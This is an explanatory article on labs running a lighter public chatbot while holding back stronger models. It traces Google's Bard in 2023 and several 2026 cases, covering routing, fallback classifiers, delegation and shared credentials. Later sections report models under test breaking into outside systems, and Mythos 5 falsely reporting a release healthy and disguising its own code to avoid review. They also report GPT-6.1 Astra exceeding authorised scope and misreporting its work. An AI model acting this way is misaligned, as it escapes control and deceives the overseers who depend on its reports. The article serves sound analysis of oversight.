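# Shipping a lighter chatbot while holding back a lab's strongest models

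## What it means to ship a lighter model and hold back a stronger one

Some AI companies run their public chatbot on one model and keep a stronger, already trained model inside the company until it passes a review. This separation can be called decoupling, because the company deliberately cuts the routes by which the chatbot could draw on the stronger model. Google ran its Bard chatbot roughly this way for a short time in 2023, and the practice returned in 2026 with far more capable models. When the purpose is safety, the company aims to give the public a useful chatbot while it finds out what the stronger model can do and how people might misuse it.

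### Models and the products around them

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, the post that opened Bard to the public, Google compared such a model to a prediction engine. Given a prompt, it picks one word at a time from those likely to follow. It doesn't always pick the most probable word, because that would make the writing dull.

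The rules for these choices are stored in the model's weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the parameters that represent the strength of the connections between nodes in a neural network. Nobody writes the rules by hand. Instead, training uses examples to adjust the weights repeatedly until the predictions improve. The result is, in practical terms, a very large file of numbers and a description of how to combine them. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model, so holding a model back means controlling who has the file and who can send requests to the machines that run it.

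A chatbot is a product built around such a file. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes an AI model, which turns inputs into outputs, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other parts, such as a user interface or content filters, into something people can use. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that much of this literature leaves the boundary between the two unclear. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture (the layout of the network), and a system as the model plus everything else, including the interface. By that definition, ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-3.5 was the model behind it in early 2023.

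The Singapore definition allows for "one or more" models, so a company can put two models behind one chatbot, or swap the model overnight, without changing the chatbot's name. Users can't directly see which model produced an answer.

Companies train models in several sizes largely because larger models cost more to run. A common rule of thumb is that a model of conventional design performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every word or word fragment it generates, so a model with four times the parameters needs about four times the computing for the same answer. A company that offers a free chatbot to a large public pays for that computing on every request. Size is only a rough guide to ability, though, and a new small model can outperform an old large one. For the purposes of decoupling, the lighter model is the less capable one, whatever its parameter count.

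### Staff use and the review before release

Between training and release, there is usually a period when only the company uses the model. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, divides a model's life into three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). During internal deployment, when the company's own staff and systems use the model for practical work, OpenAI tests its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) and monitors it closely. External deployment gives the public access, which adds the problem of misuse at scale. A model held back from the public may therefore be generating code for the company the whole time.

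A release review is the check that a model must pass before wider access. It needs a stated test and someone who decides whether the model has passed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a detailed example, covers cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. The harms it addresses are on the scale of, for example, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. For most of these risks, OpenAI describes tiers of ability. A model in the top cyber tier could, for instance, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

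The review starts with evaluations that OpenAI can run at scale. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that would indicate that a model may have reached a new tier. To check those results, it also considers slower and more expensive evidence, such as experts' attempts to get dangerous help out of the model or tests by outside organisations. It then estimates the risk that remains with safeguards in place. If that risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless further safeguards reduce it. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve the model for internal use and for release, after considering recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group and, where available, outside experts. It documents the reasons for its decision.

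OpenAI says it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by making a holistic judgement on all the evidence, rather than relying on a single score. It treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since better tools and prompting may bring out more later. A model that passes has met the company's standard for acceptable risk on the evidence available at the time, but it may not be harmless.

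### What counts as decoupling

Decoupling means that a company has a stronger model but keeps its public chatbot from drawing on it until the stronger model passes a review.

A company can hold back a stronger model only if it already has one. If its chatbot runs on the best model it has, it is holding nothing back, however modest that model is. "Stronger" should mean a measured difference in ability, with each model tested at its best.

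The word "cannot" excludes chatbots that use the stronger model for only some requests. Many products use routing, which is software that selects a model for each request. If a company sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, it saves money, but the public still gets the expensive model's answers to hard questions. The same is true of fallback, in which the stronger model answers by default and the software passes only risky requests to a weaker one. The condition applies only to the public chatbot, so a company can still meet it while using the stronger model internally or lending it to a few chosen organisations.

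The review gives the lab a reason to hold the model back and a point at which the hold can end. Every technology company has unreleased products, and most are waiting for a launch date, a price or a bug fix, so without a test that the model could fail, a hold looks much like ordinary product planning. Promising to release the model "when it's ready" is not enough, because an outsider cannot tell what would count as unready.

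Three other practices resemble decoupling and often accompany it. One is staged release, where a company gives the same model to a few testers, then to a larger group, then to everyone. The first testers are already using the strongest model on offer, and only their small number limits the danger. A decoupled chatbot can have millions of users on its first day because they are using the lighter model.

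When a lab puts a filter on a strong model, the model can still process the question, so the filter has to catch either the question or the answer. A user who finds a wording that gets past it can use everything the model can do. Changing a product can leave the underlying model untouched, as in a case Sun and colleagues discuss. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but the data may already have been embedded in the model, and disclosures could not remove it. With decoupling, a user who defeats the filter reaches only the lighter model, provided the separation is real.

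Another option is not to train a stronger model at all. More than 1,800 people had signed an open letter asking for this by the end of March 2023, according to Engadget's *Google Bard is switching to a more 'capable' language model, CEO confirms*. They wanted a pause of at least six months on AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. If nobody trains the stronger model, nobody can steal it and no employee can misuse it. Decoupling offers neither protection, since the weights exist and the company may be using them daily. But one company can decouple on its own, whereas Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, doubted that a pause could work without governments.

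### Google's Bard in 2023

Bard is a useful test of the definition because Google said so much publicly about which model it was using. Google has since renamed the product Gemini.

Pichai announced Bard on 6 February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT appeared, in Google's *An important next step on our AI journey*. Bard would at first run on a "lightweight" version of LaMDA, Google's Language Model for Dialogue Applications. The Stack reported that LaMDA models had up to 137 billion parameters, and Pichai called Bard's version "much smaller" without giving a figure. He said it needed less computing power, so Google could serve more people and collect more feedback, which it would combine with its own testing for quality, safety and factual grounding. In the same announcement, he listed PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google had first revealed in April 2022, among the company's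 newest AI technologies.

Trusted testers got Bard first. Public access followed on 21 March, according to Lokmat Times' *Sundar Pichai promises more capable Bard AI chatbot soon* (2023), and was at first limited to people in the United States and Britain who signed up. Google again described the model as a lightweight LaMDA, promised "newer, more capable models over time", and mentioned guardrails such as a cap on the number of exchanges in a conversation. Of the staged release, the guardrails and the lighter model, only the lighter model bears on decoupling.

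Users mostly preferred ChatGPT to Bard. Pichai responded at the end of March on *Hard Fork*, a New York Times podcast quoted at length in AI Business' *Google to Boost Capabilities of its Bard Chatbot*. He said Google had been careful and had released one of its smaller models, which he compared to entering a "souped-up Civic" in a race against more powerful cars. Google clearly had more capable models, he said, but he had thought it important not to use one "before we can fully make sure we can handle it well". Search Engine Journal's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Talks Bard & The Future Of Search* reports that he also said Google had not yet connected Bard to its most capable models and would do so deliberately.

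On the podcast, Pichai said that Bard would move to "some of our more capable PaLM models", perhaps by the time the episode came out. On 31 March, ten days after the public launch, Bard's product manager, Jack Krawczyk, announced that Google had improved Bard's mathematics and logic "by incorporating some of the advances we've developed in PaLM", as quoted in Android Central's *Bard gets a little smarter as Google adds some PaLM upgrades* (2023). When Google listed the change in its update notes on 10 April, Tom's Guide's *Google Bard launches 'Experiment updates'* (2023) described it as an integration of PaLM with LaMDA. These three accounts differ, and nobody outside Google could tell from them whether Google had replaced LaMDA with PaLM or only borrowed a training method from it. Replacement would have ended the separation between Bard's model and PaLM, while borrowing a method might have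 left most of that separation in place.

CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* (2023), which covers a *60 Minutes* interview broadcast in April, reports that Pichai was still holding back advanced versions of Bard for more testing. These versions could reason, plan and connect to internet search. Asked whether he was going slowly so that society could get used to the technology, Pichai said that was part of the reason, and that he also wanted to gather user feedback and build sturdier safety layers before deploying more capable models. Connecting to search is a product feature rather than a property of the model's weights, so some of what Google was holding back was not a model.

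Bard fits the definition in that Google certainly had a stronger model. PaLM had about four times as many parameters as the largest LaMDA, and Pichai said Google had better models, though he gave no measured gap in ability. The only evidence that Bard could not draw on PaLM before the upgrade is Google's word. The separation also applied only to the chatbot. By the time of the podcast, Google had announced that it was opening PaLM to outside developers through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. Some outsiders were therefore getting access to PaLM at about the time Google was explaining why Bard did not have it. This is compatible with decoupling, and even with caution, since developers are fewer than chatbot users and easier to cut off, but it makes it harder to believe that Google saw PaLM as a serious hazard.

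Google's case fits worst on the review. Being sure that "we can handle it well" is a sensible aim, but in the two launch posts and the interviews, Google did not name a test, a passing score or a person who would decide. The length of the hold doesn't show whether a review took place either. Google kept PaLM out of a public chatbot for nearly a year after the model first appeared, but the first PaLM improvements reached Bard ten days after its public launch, following many unfavourable comparisons with a competitor. Google may have finished some internal check in those ten days, but commercial pressure would explain the timing just as well.

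Google's stated motives were mixed from the start. In February Pichai justified the small model by its computing cost and spoke of responsibility in more general terms. The claim that Google had kept a more capable model out of Bard until Google could handle one came in late March, after the disappointing reception, when it also served as an excuse. The claim may still be true, but a reason a company gives before anyone complains is better evidence than one it gives afterwards. Krawczyk, announcing the PaLM improvements, said his team was always balancing new capabilities "with efficiency", and The Decoder's *Google Bard gets logic update and more capable language models* pointed out that running costs matter a great deal to a company that may face billions of queries a day. Pichai also said on *Hard Fork* that Google was being careful because it wanted to consult the publishers whose websites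 depend on its search engine, which is caution about business relations.

A lighter model in a public chatbot is weak evidence of a safety motive, because a company that cared only about its computing bill would have made the same choice. A company holding back its stronger model because of cost would release it once it became cheaper to run or customers would pay for it. A company holding it back for safety would wait, even if it could afford to serve it, until the model had passed a test it could have failed. Google published a date for Bard's upgrade and a list of improvements, but no test result with either.

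## The links that can remain between a chatbot and a stronger model

Google's announcement that Bard had gained something from PaLM was hard to interpret because a chatbot can benefit from a stronger model in several ways. PaLM could have answered Bard's users directly, answered only their mathematics questions, or supplied examples for training LaMDA. Each would be a link, a route by which a stronger model's abilities, outputs or traits can reach a chatbot's users.

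Most of the possible links fall into six types. The stronger model can answer users itself (serving). Software can send it some of their requests (routing), or the chatbot's own model can call on it for part of a job (delegation). The stronger model can also supply data or grades for training the lighter model, use the same machines or passwords as the chatbot, or help the company's staff build the chatbot. A company can cut some of these links and keep others.

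### Serving

Serving means the company loads the stronger model's weights onto the machines that answer the public. This can be hard to tell from product names. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a new model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the release, describes them as two configurations of one model with the same underlying weights. Anthropic offers Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small number of vetted partners. Anyone can use Fable 5, which has extra safeguards against misuse in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic had kept an earlier Mythos model from the public because of its hacking ability.

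Fable 5 is therefore not a lighter model in the sense used here. The public uses the same weights as the version Anthropic is holding back, which lacks the extra safeguards. Anthropic did the same with the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the September release.

Anthropic considers its cybersecurity safeguards extremely difficult to break, "though not impossible", and a user who did break them would have access to Mythos 5's hacking skills.

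To cut the serving link, a company has to keep the held-back model's weights off every machine that answers the public, whatever the product is called. The same applies to compressed or lightly retrained copies, which would keep most of the original's abilities. Verifying this requires checking which weights file the servers load, because a product's name doesn't show which model is running.

### Routing, and how Fable 5 falls back to Opus 4.8

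Fable 5 is also the best-documented case of routing, in the form of a fallback. Classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise particular kinds of text, check each request. The ones Anthropic added for Fable 5 look for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, work that would speed up frontier AI development, and attempts at distillation (training another model on Fable's outputs). Fable 5 answers unless a classifier triggers. When one does, Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps pass the request to the latest Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at launch, and tell the user which model handled it. Developers who connect through the API get a refusal with a stated reason by default. They can retry the request on another model themselves or have Anthropic's servers do so automatically.

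Sending such requests to the weaker model is safer because it is worse at them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk tasks. Anthropic found that Fable 5 with its classifiers on performed much like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, while Mythos 5 scored far higher on skills such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw).

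A reply can contain text from both models. *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for developers, explains that a classifier can stop Fable before it starts writing or partway through. If the text is already streaming to the user and the developer has turned on automatic fallback, the weaker model receives what Fable has written so far and continues from there. If the reply isn't streaming, the software discards the partial text and the weaker model starts from the beginning. In both cases the response includes a marker at the handoff and enough information to identify the model that took over.

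After a handoff, Anthropic's servers keep a record of it for about an hour and send later requests in that conversation straight to the weaker model. This avoids retrying Fable on a conversation that its classifiers would probably stop again. These later replies name the model that answered but have no handoff marker, because no model declined the request. A researcher who counted only the markers would therefore credit Fable with some answers that Opus wrote. Inspect, the testing tool of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), avoids this mistake by recording which model served each answer, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*.

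More than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no fallback in early data, according to Anthropic's launch post, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. In those sessions, Anthropic wrote, Fable 5's performance was "effectively the same as that of Mythos 5". The figure counts sessions rather than requests, so even a long session with a single fallback is excluded from the 95%. It also doesn't show how many fallbacks were necessary. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that a writer triggered a downgrade the day after launch by asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" By the time the article appeared, Fable answered the question normally.

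A figure like this would damage a company's claim of decoupling, because it means the public had the strong model throughout more than 95% of sessions. Sending only the hard questions to the stronger model would lower the figure, but the company would be no closer to decoupling.

Cutting the routing link means removing the held-back model from every list of models that may receive public requests. One such list, in Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, names Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as the only permitted fallback models for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The company also has to keep the held-back model out of backup systems and out of trials that quietly give a small fraction of users a new model. Outsiders could easily miss a trial on one request in a thousand.

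### The plan to weaken some answers without telling users

The fallback notifies users that they are getting a weaker model. For one subject, Anthropic at first planned to weaken the answers without telling users.

The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the original passage from the system card in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). According to the passage, when users asked for help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models, Fable 5 would keep answering rather than fall back to Opus, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness in ways users could not see. The passage named three possible methods: prompt modification, which changes the text the model receives; steering vectors, which adjust the model's internal calculations as it runs to push its behaviour in a chosen direction; and parameter-efficient fine-tuning,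 which trains a small number of weights to change the model's behaviour. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic said it restricted this work because it worried that Fable would help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards, and because its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models. Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, who called the arrangement "appalling", and the policy analyst Dean Ball, who called it "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried.

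Late on the evening after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said that requests of this kind would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like those about cybersecurity and biology. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for hiding the limits. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to get right. Hidden limits could be narrower, which let the company ship quickly with very few false alarms. It revised the system card on 11 June, two days after publishing it.

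The engineering argument for hidden limits has some merit, because a visible refusal lets an attacker see immediately which wordings work. Anthropic now charges for some refused requests, including those about frontier AI development, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. But honest users also need feedback when they get a bad answer, and with hidden limits they couldn't have told a deliberately weakened reply from an ordinary mistake.

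The episode also shows that a model's label can stay the same while its behaviour changes. Under the original plan, a weakened reply would still have carried the name Fable 5, which would have been accurate at least for the main weights. The critics learned of the plan from page 13 of a 319-page document that Anthropic had chosen to publish, and none of those quoted had noticed it from the answers. A company that can change a model's behaviour without changing its label can make the chatbot better as easily as worse. Anyone who relies on the label to confirm that a chatbot runs on a lighter model therefore also relies on the company to disclose such changes.

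### Delegation, and one developer's reading of the Muse logs

In delegation, the chatbot's own model hands part of the work to another model and uses the result to write its answer, whereas in routing one model takes over the whole reply. The chatbot may call the other model as a tool or start it as a subagent, which is a second agent that carries out part of a longer task. A label could accurately name the model that wrote the final reply but omit the model that did the hard part.

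Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched on 8 September 2026, gave outsiders a rare look at delegation. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) says it is built on Meta's latest models and runs on a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer) in Meta's cloud. Android Authority's *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark.

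Two weeks after the launch, developer Peter James asked Muse to archive the files it could see and send them to his Google Drive, and it did. James (2026) reports in *I asked Meta’s Muse for its filesystem* that the archive was 6.8 gigabytes when unpacked. It appeared to hold everything on the Linux system that Meta had assigned to his session, including the agents' logs.

Muse records which model each agent session uses. In *Is Meta's Muse secretly running an OpenAI model?* (2026), James reports that all but one of the sessions in his logs ran on Avocado, which Quartz (2026) gives as the internal codename of the model Meta released in April. Those sessions therefore fit Meta's public account. The exception, a subagent session on 21 September, used a model called "azure/muse-special".

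James's best guess is that "muse-special" is an OpenAI model under another name. Muse's software described the connection as a client for GPT models running through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. The list of available models placed "muse-special" next to a version of GPT-5.6. The session's log contained encrypted text in a format that James associates with OpenAI, and its tool calls had identifiers in OpenAI's style, unlike those in the Avocado sessions.

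The guess is reasonable, but the logs are good evidence only that, at least once, Muse's software assigned part of a user's job to a model recorded under a different name from the usual one. They don't show which weights were behind that name or that the model was stronger than Avocado. James could not find out which GPT model it might be or why the subagent used it. The logs come from one user's machine over a short period, so they can't show how often this happens to others.

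They show no sign of a held-back Meta model either. If James is right, the helper belonged to a different company. The case shows that delegation to a held-back model would be almost invisible to an outsider. James found the session only because Muse handed over files that users don't normally see.

A clean log would also have been weak evidence. The software on the virtual machine sends its requests to Meta's servers under a model name, but Meta ultimately chooses the model on the server, as James points out. Meta could replace the model behind "Avocado" without changing a line in the user's log.

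Meta does not appear to have explained "muse-special" in public. James writes that company executives contacted him after his first article and explained their thinking, but he reports nothing they said about this model. Mezha.Media's *Meta розглядає можливість використання моделей Gemini та ChatGPT для вдосконалення власних додатків* reported that Meta was considering Google's and OpenAI's models for its apps in 2025. A spokesperson said at the time that Meta's strategy included both partnerships and building its own models. That strategy would make it unsurprising for Muse to use an OpenAI model, but it doesn't confirm that Muse does.

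Meta has been more open about adding a stronger model of its own to Muse. In October it announced that it would add Muse Wonder for demanding tasks such as generating artifacts (finished pieces of work), starting with subscribers, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026). Meta could do this by delegation or routing. It already sells access to Muse Wonder, so this doesn't bypass a hold on the model. If Muse Wonder were still awaiting a release review, the same arrangement would end the separation between the chatbot and the held-back model for every task that used it.

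To cut the delegation link, a company must ensure that none of the chatbot's tools or subagents can reach the held-back model, directly or through another service. A search tool, for example, might use a stronger model to summarise web pages before passing them to the chatbot, and checking the chatbot's list of tools would not reveal this. It is safer to have the held-back model's servers reject any request that originates in a public product.

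### Training

Serving, routing and delegation happen while a user waits for an answer, whereas training happens earlier. A stronger model can write examples for the lighter model to learn from, which is distillation, or grade the lighter model's attempts so that training favours the better ones. Afterwards the lighter model keeps what it learned, even if it runs on an isolated machine.

Companies commonly train models on other models' outputs. Anthropic lists synthetic data generated by other models among the training material for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but doesn't name those models. Quartz reports that the training data for Meta's April model drew on open systems from Alibaba, OpenAI and Google, and a Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company uses distillation to learn from openly available models. This link matters for decoupling when the source is a held-back model, but in these examples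 the source is either unnamed or already public.

Delegation can also produce training data. When a chatbot hands work to a stronger model, the reply comes back to the company's servers, where the company can save it. James considered whether Meta was using Muse to distil other companies' models and concluded that it wasn't, largely because the "muse-special" model's detailed reasoning arrived encrypted and Muse's software barred it from use in training. The encryption makes distillation less useful, but Meta could still read the replies and tool calls, and a company can distil from those alone. James's files contain no evidence that Meta did this.

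To cut the training link, a company has to keep the held-back model's outputs and grades out of the lighter model's training, and keep records good enough to prove it. Dates can show that there is no link if the company finished training the lighter model before the stronger one existed and has not updated it since. If the lighter model has already been trained on the stronger model's outputs or grades, changing the servers won't remove the effect. The reliable remedy is to train the lighter model again without that material.

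### Shared machines, networks and credentials

Even if a chatbot and a held-back model never exchange requests, they may be on the same network, use the same storage or be accessible with the same passwords and access keys. A fault, an intruder or one of the models could then open a route between them, even if nobody planned for the chatbot to use the stronger model.

Muse is again an example, although the models involved belong to other companies. Besides Avocado, its software listed several Claude and GPT models and Kimi K3. James cautions that the list shows which models the software can contact, not which ones Muse has used. He also found files on the virtual machine that held access keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Only the service that passes requests to models had permission to read them, which is sensible but makes the separation depend on that service working correctly. A comment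 in the file described one setting as a live "kill switch" for the connection to Anthropic. Switching off a connection is weaker than removing it, because the keys and software stay in place and the company can reverse the setting in seconds.

The held-back model can also cross the boundary itself. By August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed cases in which models under test got into outside systems, according to Fortune (2026). A company that relies on a test environment to keep its strongest model separate from its chatbot therefore has to consider that the model may get out of that environment.

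Cutting the link through shared infrastructure requires separate machines, networks and accounts for the chatbot and the held-back model. The chatbot's systems must also hold no key that the held-back model's servers would accept. This separation is expensive because companies save money and effort by running everything on one cloud with one login system. It is also hard to complete, since any shared service, even one that collects error logs, is a possible route from the chatbot to the held-back model.

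### Staff who use the stronger model to build the chatbot

The last link is employees' use of the stronger model. While that model is in internal deployment, engineers may use it to write the chatbot's code, choose the chatbot's settings or test its successor. Users then receive a product built partly with the held-back model, although they can't query that model themselves.

Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 extensively before its release. In one example Anthropic gives, a product engineer used the model to add an optional setting for two tools in Claude Code, the company's coding product. Staff also used it to translate prompts for safety evaluations and to strengthen the software that runs evaluations. A held-back model that does evaluation work like this could influence the tests that other models have to pass.

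The public mostly receives ordinary software by this route. A user can't extract hacking advice from a menu option, even if a powerful model wrote the code for it. The risk is that reviewers miss mistakes or deliberate flaws in the code. Anthropic lists some relevant failures in the same document. In one case, Mythos 5 reported that a production release was healthy without doing enough checks to confirm it. In another, it tried to pass off its own code as a person's to avoid a second review.

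A company could cut the staff link by barring everyone who works on the chatbot from using the held-back model. Few companies would want to, because faster engineering is a large part of a held-back model's value to them. A milder option is to record which changes the model contributed to and have someone else review each one. Anthropic's example of disguised code is a problem for this approach, because the record is only useful if the model's work is correctly attributed to it.

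### What "not connected" usually covers

When a company says that its chatbot is not connected to its strongest model, it usually means that no stronger model takes part in answering a user's request. This is the natural reading, and it rules out serving, routing and delegation. Pichai's remark that Google had not yet connected Bard to its most capable models would have been true in this sense even if Google had used PaLM to train LaMDA, run both on the same network and let Bard's engineers use PaLM every day.

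These three cuts are the minimum for decoupling. They prevent users from putting new questions to the stronger model, however the questions are worded. They do not remove anything the lighter model has already learned from it, and they can fail if the two systems share a password. A claim of separation is therefore much easier to judge when the company states which links it has cut. Some examples in the table illustrate only the route, because the models involved were already public or belonged to another company.

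| Link | How the stronger model reaches users | Example | What cutting it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving | It answers them itself | Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 | Keeping its weights, and close copies of them, off all public servers |
| Routing | Software sends it some of their requests | Fable 5 answers unless a classifier diverts the request to Opus | Removing it from every list of permitted models, including those for backups and trials |
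| Delegation | The chatbot's model gives it part of a job | One Muse subagent ran on "azure/muse-special" | Making its servers reject requests from public products, including indirect ones |
| Training | It wrote examples or gave grades for the lighter model | Meta distils from openly available models | Keeping its outputs and grades out of training, or retraining without them |
| Shared machines, networks or credentials | A fault, an intruder or a model opens a route | Muse's virtual machine held keys for other companies' models | Separate machines, networks and accounts, with no shared keys |
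| Staff use | Employees build the chatbot with its help | An Anthropic engineer used Mythos 5 on Claude Code | Barring product teams from using it, or recording and reviewing its contributions |

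## How labs held back their strongest models in 2026

Between April and November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each kept at least one of their strongest models from the public. The shortest hold lasted 13 days, while one that began in April was still in place in the autumn. The companies mostly cited the risk of misuse or a model's poor behavior in tests. The US government intervened twice in June.

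Google's decision to hold back PaLM in 2023 was hard to judge because Google never named a test the model had to pass. A release review differs from an open-ended delay in four ways. The company states what the model has to pass, so that outsiders can later check whether it kept to that standard. It gathers evidence, preferably including some from people who don't profit from a release. An identifiable person makes the decision. Finally, a pass leads to release, and a failure leads to repair, replacement or abandonment. Without these set outcomes, a company can keep testing a model for as long as it likes.

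### Claude Mythos Preview, from April

In April, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. The company warned that malicious hackers could use the model's skill at finding software flaws to attack critical computer networks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. A few organisations received the model through Project Glasswing, a programme that lets them use it to secure their software. Ordinary users of the Claude chatbot stayed on weaker models.

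The investor David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of technology advisers, disliked Anthropic's warning but accepted part of it. He complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington and alarmed everyone by describing a "cyber weapon", but he said there was "some truth to it" because the model did have advanced cyber capabilities. Sacks is a political adviser rather than a tester, but he had no obvious reason to flatter the company.

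Anthropic therefore had a stronger model, a public chatbot that apparently ran without it, and a plausible safety reason for keeping the model out of the chatbot. What would have led Anthropic to release the model more widely is much less clear. Xataka (2026), a Spanish technology site that reviewed the year's restricted launches in the autumn, found that only a few organisations still had access to Mythos Preview. It reported no test that would open the model to anyone else, and complained that the companies decide who gets such models by criteria that outsiders can't audit.

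Anthropic continued to hold back Mythos Preview, but in June it offered the public a newer model of the same class with extra safeguards.

### Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released the newer model to the public as Fable 5 and to vetted partners as Mythos 5. The two share the same weights, so the release was not decoupling in the strict sense. The public release depended on Anthropic's judgment that Fable's filters, with their fallback to Opus 4.8, were strong enough for general use.

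The arrangement lasted only days before the Trump administration issued a directive blocking foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic complied by taking both offline for everyone. Xataka says the suspension lasted almost three weeks and attributes it to US export controls (rules on which technologies foreigners may receive).

During those weeks, Anthropic had a stronger trained model, while the public had only Opus 4.8 and older models. This was closer to decoupling than the original launch was, but nobody had planned it as a safety measure, and it still lacked a review. Export controls determine who may receive a technology, and the Los Angeles Times reports no test that Fable 5 could have passed to return.

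Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former security chief at Facebook, also disputed the evidence, saying that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the government's action. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. Amazon's research is not disinterested, because the company is Anthropic's main cloud backer, and Stamos works for an AI security company. But if he was right, the government had singled out one model for abilities that other public models already had.

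Both models came back after the suspension, and by mid-November the public version had reached Fable 5.2.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the 30-day access period

Earlier in June, Trump had signed an executive order on AI oversight. It set up a voluntary framework that lets the federal government examine the most advanced AI systems for national security risks for up to 30 days before their public release. Officials were still developing the framework when its first big test came.

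In late June, OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, only a "small group of trusted partners" approved by the government would have access for the time being to GPT-5.6 Sol, then its newest model. The group had about 20 members, whom OpenAI did not name. Other ChatGPT users stayed on earlier models.

OpenAI gave two explanations for Sol's phased release that are hard to reconcile. It said that Sol did not cross the company's own risk threshold and was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks. On that account, Sol had passed OpenAI's review, and only the government was preventing a normal release. But OpenAI also said that Sol's abilities were a "step change", that combining it with other tools could bring unforeseen risks, and that it had chosen stronger safeguards and a phased release because of this uncertainty. A company that has to accept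 a delay has some reason to present it as its own caution. In the same statement, OpenAI said it did not want this kind of government access process to become "the long-term default".

The hold ended within weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* dates that release to a little under two months before GPT-6 Astra launched in early September, which puts it in the first half of July.

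The 30-day limit gives the government's review an exit, one of the four marks of a review, and protects companies from an endless delay. It doesn't set a standard, however. If officials found something alarming, a voluntary scheme would leave the next step to negotiation. The talks over Sol involved OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who spoke to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about the release two days before the announcement.

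In June, Anthropic had to obey a government directive about models it had already released. Later that month, OpenAI agreed to a government request about a model it was about to release, though it may not have felt free to refuse so soon after the directive to Anthropic.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar"

On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. By then Astra was the company's most capable line of models, and Sol had become the cheaper line for everyday work. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product.

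OpenAI was concerned about how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved. In tests, the model sometimes went beyond the authorised task without checking with the user. It also sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and showed more of this deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", or in how it reported its work.

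Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains how an improvement may have contributed to the problem. Jain said the model had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to slacken when a task got difficult. OpenAI wants an agent to persist when it meets an obstacle, but a model that has learned to do this may also persist when the obstacle is a missing permission.

#### What the public had instead

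Customers kept access to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun releasing in early September, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users and developers. Astra was itself a strong model. According to Engadget, it achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit software flaws, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also placed it in "critical", its top tier for cybersecurity.

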